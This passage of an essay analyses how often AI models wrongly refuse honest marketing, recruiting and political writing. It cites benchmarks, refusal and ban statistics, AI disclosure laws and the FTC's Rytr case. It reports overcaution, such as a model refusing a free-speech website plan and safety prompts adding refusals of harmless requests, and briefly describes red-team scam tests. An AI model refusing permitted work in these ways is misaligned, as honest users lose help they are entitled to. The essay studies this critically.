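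A rule can be right even when it refuses far more honest requests than fraudulent ones. With the illustrative figures used earlier for the expected-cost rule, each blocked fraudulent request prevents $50 of harm, so the 16 prevent $800, or $1.60 for each honest request refused. A refusal would therefore be worth it if it delayed an honest user by a few seconds, but not if it took up a small charity's afternoon.

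### What over-refusal benchmarks measure

Researchers usually test for over-refusal with prompts that sound dangerous but are safe. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who asks how to "kill a python process", meaning to stop a running program. XSTest, a standard benchmark, pairs safe prompts with similar unsafe ones. OR-Bench, another benchmark, collects harmless prompts that resemble ones a model should refuse.

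Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, ran these and two other benchmarks on 21 open-weight models, most of them now old. On OR-Bench, the models refused between 0.26% and 40.70% of the harmless prompts. The models that refused more harmless prompts were not reliably safer, as refusal of harmless prompts had almost no correlation with compliance with harmful ones (r = −0.03). Airavata, which had the highest refusal rate, still answered 11.7% of the harmful prompts unsafely, while Qwen-2.5-7B had rates below 1% for both kinds of error.

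Al Hasan and Biswas found that many of the wrongly refused prompts concerned persuasion, political disagreement or sensitive social topics. For example, Llama-3-8B refused to help plan a website for debatable content with a focus on freedom of speech.

However, benchmarks and training sets seldom treat marketing as its own subject. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes FakeHarm, a set of training prompts meant to stop models from refusing requests just because they contain alarming words. Its 18 types include figures of speech, fiction, satire and questions about public figures, but not sales or recruiting. Adding those categories would not be enough, because the note to Maya contains no alarming words. If a model refused the note, the refusal would probably rest on an assumption about the sender, and prompts about killing a Python process do not test that.

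Recent models do very well on tests of this general kind. Anthropic tests its models on harmless requests about sensitive subjects in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The last column below shows the results of applying the rates on claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, to the 9,980 honest requests in the example.

| Model | Refused through the API | Refused on claude.ai | Honest requests refused out of 9,980 at the claude.ai rate |
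|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 34 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 47 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 59 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 154 |

The true numbers could be lower for outreach, since most sales emails are less sensitive than the test prompts, and higher for personas or realistic scam text.

The two columns of rates differ mainly because claude.ai adds a system prompt with safety instructions. For Fable 5.1, that prompt raised the share of harmful requests handled safely from 94.67% to 99.53%, but also led the model to refuse 0.34% of harmless ones. Honest outreach requests greatly outnumber fraudulent ones, so if the same percentages applied to the 10,000 requests in the example, the system prompt would lead the model to handle one more fraudulent request safely and refuse 34 more honest ones.

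Anthropic ran these tests without the extra safeguards it uses in its products, which can add many refusals. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Claude Fable 5 handed roughly 8% of ordinary benchmark tasks over to an older model. Most of those tasks were science questions, so the figure doesn't directly measure the effect on marketing, but it does show that a model's own refusal rate can badly understate what users experience.

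Political writing is the closest thing to marketing that Anthropic tests regularly. Anthropic (2026) gives its models 1,350 pairs of requests from opposite political perspectives and checks, among other things, whether the models refuse. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused less often than Sonnet 5. In a separate election test, Claude Haiku 5.5 refused about one of 300 legitimate requests (0.33%).

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* reports safety tests for disallowed content, scored mainly by the share of answers that were not unsafe. A model could get a perfect score by refusing everything, so readers also need a measure of over-refusal.

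Nobody appears to have published data on how often current models refuse to write honest sales emails, recruiting notes or customer personas, or on how much those refusals harm the people who asked. A provider could study this by collecting such requests from agencies, charities and small firms, counting the refusals, and recording whether each user rephrased, went to another company or gave up. Until someone does, the 5% in the worked example remains an assumption.

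### Bans, appeals and reversals

Anthropic, at least, publishes figures on bans. The table combines its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) with figures for two earlier half-years from Anthropic (2025).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
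| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Between the last two periods, bans rose almost eightfold and reversals about 25-fold. The share of banned users who appealed stayed at about 3.5%, but their appeals succeeded three times as often. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, or its reviewers may have become more willing to reverse a ban.

The 42,000 reversals undercount the mistakes, since some people who wrongly lost an account never appealed, perhaps because opening a new one was easier. If 10.6% of all bans had been wrong, about 1.2 million people would have lost their accounts unfairly. That estimate is probably far too high, because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal.

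The figures also don't show how many bans involved fraud or writing of any kind. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* lists repeated policy violations as one ground for a ban, along with breaching the terms of service and creating an account from an unsupported location. The total therefore counts a recruiter banned for a suspicious pattern of messages the same way as a student banned for signing up in an unsupported country.

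A spam filter could have a tiny error rate over all mail and a much larger one for marketing, and the same could be true of a model's refusals. Google said in 2015 that less than 0.05% of wanted mail ended up in Gmail's spam folder. Validity, a company that sells tools for getting email delivered, has estimated that about one in six legitimate marketing emails fails to reach the inbox. The two figures measure different things, and each company has an interest in its own figure.

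Figures from advertising review are less useful. Google reported suspending 39.2 million advertiser accounts in 2024, but that total can't show how many of the advertisers were honest.

### A political ban that Anthropic narrowed

Anthropic used to prohibit all lobbying and campaign content because it did not know how AI-generated text might affect elections. In August 2025, it announced that it would narrow the ban from 15 September, after users said the rule also limited policy research, civic education and ordinary political writing. The new rule prohibits uses that deceive people or disrupt democratic processes, as well as voter and campaign targeting.

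Anthropic did not say how much legitimate work the old rule had blocked, so its decision to narrow the rule is evidence that some was blocked, but not of how much. The company still considered the risks to elections serious. It narrowed the rule because the subject of a request had turned out to be a poor guide to whether it was harmful.

A later test shows how a model can apply the narrower rule. A simulated user asked Claude Mythos 5.1, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.1, for help with a social media campaign. According to Anthropic, the model helped with the legitimate messaging but declined to produce a coordinated posting schedule and a backdated history for each account, which would have made the accounts look like independent voices. A blanket ban would have blocked the legitimate messaging too. OpenAI still bars political campaigning, so a town council candidate could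 get help with a leaflet under Anthropic's policy but not under OpenAI's.

### Practices that are neither clearly honest nor clearly fraudulent

Some commercial writing misleads people without being a scam, and some only makes them uncomfortable. The FTC generally considers a claim or omission deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material to their choices. A model that refused everything distasteful would refuse much writing that isn't deceptive by this standard.

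Some creators on subscription sites, for example, hire people to answer fans' private messages in the creator's name. A fan who pays by the message may be paying for the creator's own attention, although defenders can point out that celebrities have long had staff to answer their mail and that many fans are paying for entertainment. If the creator promises personal replies, who writes them is probably material and the promise is probably deceptive. The case for calling it deception is much weaker if the profile says that a team helps with messages. A model could reasonably write in the creator's voice for such a team, but it should not write "yes, it's really me" for a worker who has revealed that they aren't the creator.

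A buyer asking about solar panels may not know that "Jake", the friendly sales agent who answers, is software. Many buyers would not care as long as the answers are right. Others would trust Jake's claim to have the same panels on his own roof, which is false whether or not the company discloses that he is an AI. The rules are stricter for phone calls. In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under US telemarketing law, so callers generally need consent before using them.

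Invented testimonials are the clearest case of deception. The FTC's Consumer Review Rule, in force since October 2024, prohibits businesses from creating or selling reviews by people who do not exist or who never used the product. An honest designer may still want a made-up quotation to fill space in a draft web page, and a model can write one that is clearly a sample.

High-pressure selling is often lawful. A shop may say that its sale ends on Sunday if that is true, but a countdown clock that restarts for each visitor shows a false deadline. EU and UK law specifically prohibit rushing buyers by falsely claiming that an offer will last only a very limited time. US law sometimes deals with pressure by letting buyers cancel. The FTC's Cooling-Off Rule, for example, gives them three business days to cancel many sales made at their homes. An AI assistant asked to write an urgent advert usually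 can't check the deadline, but it can ask the user when the offer ends.

### Laws that require AI disclosure

Several laws now require businesses to tell people that they are dealing with an AI. These laws differ in whom they cover and what triggers the duty.

| Law | Who must disclose | When |
|---|---|---|
| California's bot law (2019) | People who use bots to sell goods or influence votes | When they would otherwise be knowingly deceiving someone about the bot's identity and message |
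| Utah's AI disclosure law (2024, amended 2025) | Businesses that use generative AI in consumer transactions | When the consumer clearly asks; licensed professions have an additional duty in high-risk interactions |
| Maine's chatbot law (2025) | Businesses that use chatbots with consumers | When a reasonable consumer might think the chatbot is human |
| New York's companion law (November 2025) | Operators of AI companions | At the start of an interaction, though not more than once a day, and every three hours as it continues |
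| California's companion law (January 2026) | Operators of companion chatbots | When a reasonable person would think the chatbot is human, with extra reminders for minors |
| Article 50 of the EU's AI Act (start date August 2026) | Providers of AI systems that interact directly with people | Unless the use of AI is obvious |

These rules generally don't require a recruiter to disclose that a model drafted the note to Maya, because the recruiter reads and sends it and Maya is dealing with a person. The same is true of the shy dater's reply about baking. If the recruiter let an AI agent write to Maya and answer her questions, the EU rule could apply, but a US law about consumer transactions might not, because Maya is considering a job, not buying something.

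The trigger matters a lot in practice. Under Utah's general rule, a consumer has to ask clearly, and most of the responses that *RealityTest* collected did not ask clearly. The Maine rule and the two companion laws protect people who never think to ask. The operator who told Lena, the fictional companion from Lisbon, to say she was human would probably break both companion laws.

These laws also don't cover many of the disputed cases. A human chat worker who pretends to be a creator is not a bot, so only ordinary consumer law applies. California's bot law defines a bot as an account whose actions are substantially not the work of a person. The dating-app studio GTG-15001 paid gig workers to tap one of three suggested replies, and an arrangement like that might not meet the definition even when software wrote every word.

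### The Rytr case

One US case tested whether a regulator could prohibit a writing tool because of what customers might do with the text. Rytr sells an AI writing assistant with a feature, "Testimonial & Review", that wrote product reviews. The FTC filed a complaint against the company in September 2024 as part of Operation AI Comply, a group of five cases. According to Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*, three of them were against familiar business-opportunity scams that claimed to use AI. The Rytr case was different because the company itself had not lied to the people who read the reviews.

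The FTC objected that the tool let subscribers turn a short, generic input into any number of detailed, genuine-sounding reviews. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation* reports that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews, in some cases within a single month. The agency concluded that the feature's "likely only use" was to help people post fake reviews, and that it had little or no legitimate use.

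The complaint alleged that Rytr had given its customers the "means and instrumentalities" of deception, a theory that holds a supplier responsible for equipping others to deceive. It also alleged that offering the service was itself an unfair practice. Rytr settled, and the final order of December 2024 barred it from selling any review or testimonial generator for 20 years.

Two Republican commissioners dissented. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*, Andrew Ferguson argued that the tool had lawful and unlawful uses and was not deceptive in itself. The FTC had not alleged that Rytr knew its customers were using the tool to deceive anyone. Requiring such knowledge would be close to the standard that courts apply to suppliers such as drug wholesalers and gun makers.

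Ferguson later became the FTC's chair, and on 22 December 2025 he and Mark Meador set the order aside. Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025) notes that the two, both Republicans, were the only members then serving on the five-seat commission. Their first main reason was that the complaint had not met the legal requirements of the FTC Act. The second, according to Alston & Bird's *FTC Reverses Rytr Consent Order Amid Push for Federal AI Standards*, was that the order unduly burdened AI innovation, contrary to the Trump administration's AI policy. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) quotes the agency's view that the law does not support condemning a service for its potential misuse alone.

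A customer who really bought a kettle might want help turning a few notes into a readable review, so Rytr's review feature had at least some honest use. But no customer has tens of thousands of genuine experiences to describe in a month. Rytr could have limited or investigated the subscribers who generated that many reviews without removing the feature for everyone. The original order went further than this evidence required, but its withdrawal left no order against Rytr even for the heaviest use.

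Fake reviews remained illegal after the reversal. In the same week, Mondaq published news about violations of the Consumer Review Rule, which applies to the businesses behind such reviews. A provider should not treat the reversal as permission to write testimonials for a customer who has said the reviewers do not exist.

### Alternatives to refusal

Asking a question is often the alternative to refusal that is easiest for honest users. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* found that the model asked more clarifying questions than its predecessor, which helped resolve doubtful requests later in the conversation. Anthropic also observed Claude Sonnet 5 asking what an item was for before starting work on it. An honest recruiter can name the employer in a few seconds, and an investigator can check any answer a fraudster invents.

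Suppose, again with invented numbers, that being refused costs each of the 499 honest people in the example $2. Refusal then costs $998 and prevents $800 of harm, so it isn't worthwhile. Suppose instead that the provider asks all 515 people a question that takes 30 seconds to answer. At $15 an hour, that costs the honest users about $62 in total. If the question stops only half of the 16 fraudsters, it still prevents $400 of harm.

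Asking users for their reasons helps only if the model weighs the answers properly. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested four small open-weight models on harmless prompts and found that they refused more often when the user began by claiming an authority the model could not verify. The effect varied by model and language, and was much weaker in German than in French. A fraud trainer who explains her job could therefore be refused more often than someone who gives no explanation. Large commercial models may behave differently, but a provider should test this before telling its model to ask for reasons.

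When a request depends on facts the model doesn't have, it can leave blanks for them, such as the employer, the salary, the date a sale ends, or the shy dater's own story about baking. Fraudsters can still fill the blanks with lies, but the model won't have invented them. Blanks matter most for details that make a stranger seem accountable, such as the phone numbers that Kimi K3 invented in Squire's furniture sales. A review tool could likewise ask customers what they bought and what happened, and use only their answers.

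A model can also help with the honest part of a task and refuse the dishonest part. In one romance-scam test described by Anthropic, a simulated user asked for ordinary dating-profile tips, then gradually moved towards inventing professional credentials. Claude Opus 4.7 helped with the profile but refused as the requests escalated. Refusing requests like the first one would treat honest people as suspected scammers.

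Adding an AI label works best when software conducts the conversation, because the label hurts a romance scam far more than an honest shop. A label is less useful on a draft that a person will send, because the sender can easily delete it and few readers need to know that a recruiter had help with the wording.

Rate limits restrict bulk output while still allowing single messages. A limit of 20 reviews a month would hardly have affected a Rytr subscriber describing real purchases, but it would have stopped anyone from producing tens of thousands. Agencies and charities, which also write in bulk, would need a quick way to raise their limits. Providers can also explain a limit openly, whereas a customer who gets an unexplained refusal may not know what to change.

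Customer verification is too much trouble for a single recruiting note, but it could be the best option for the fraud trainer. She needs text that a model should often refuse to write for a stranger, and a placeholder or disclosure label would make her exercise unrealistic. A provider could confirm her employer once, then let her produce convincing scam messages for her classes while watching the account for signs that the messages are going to anyone else.
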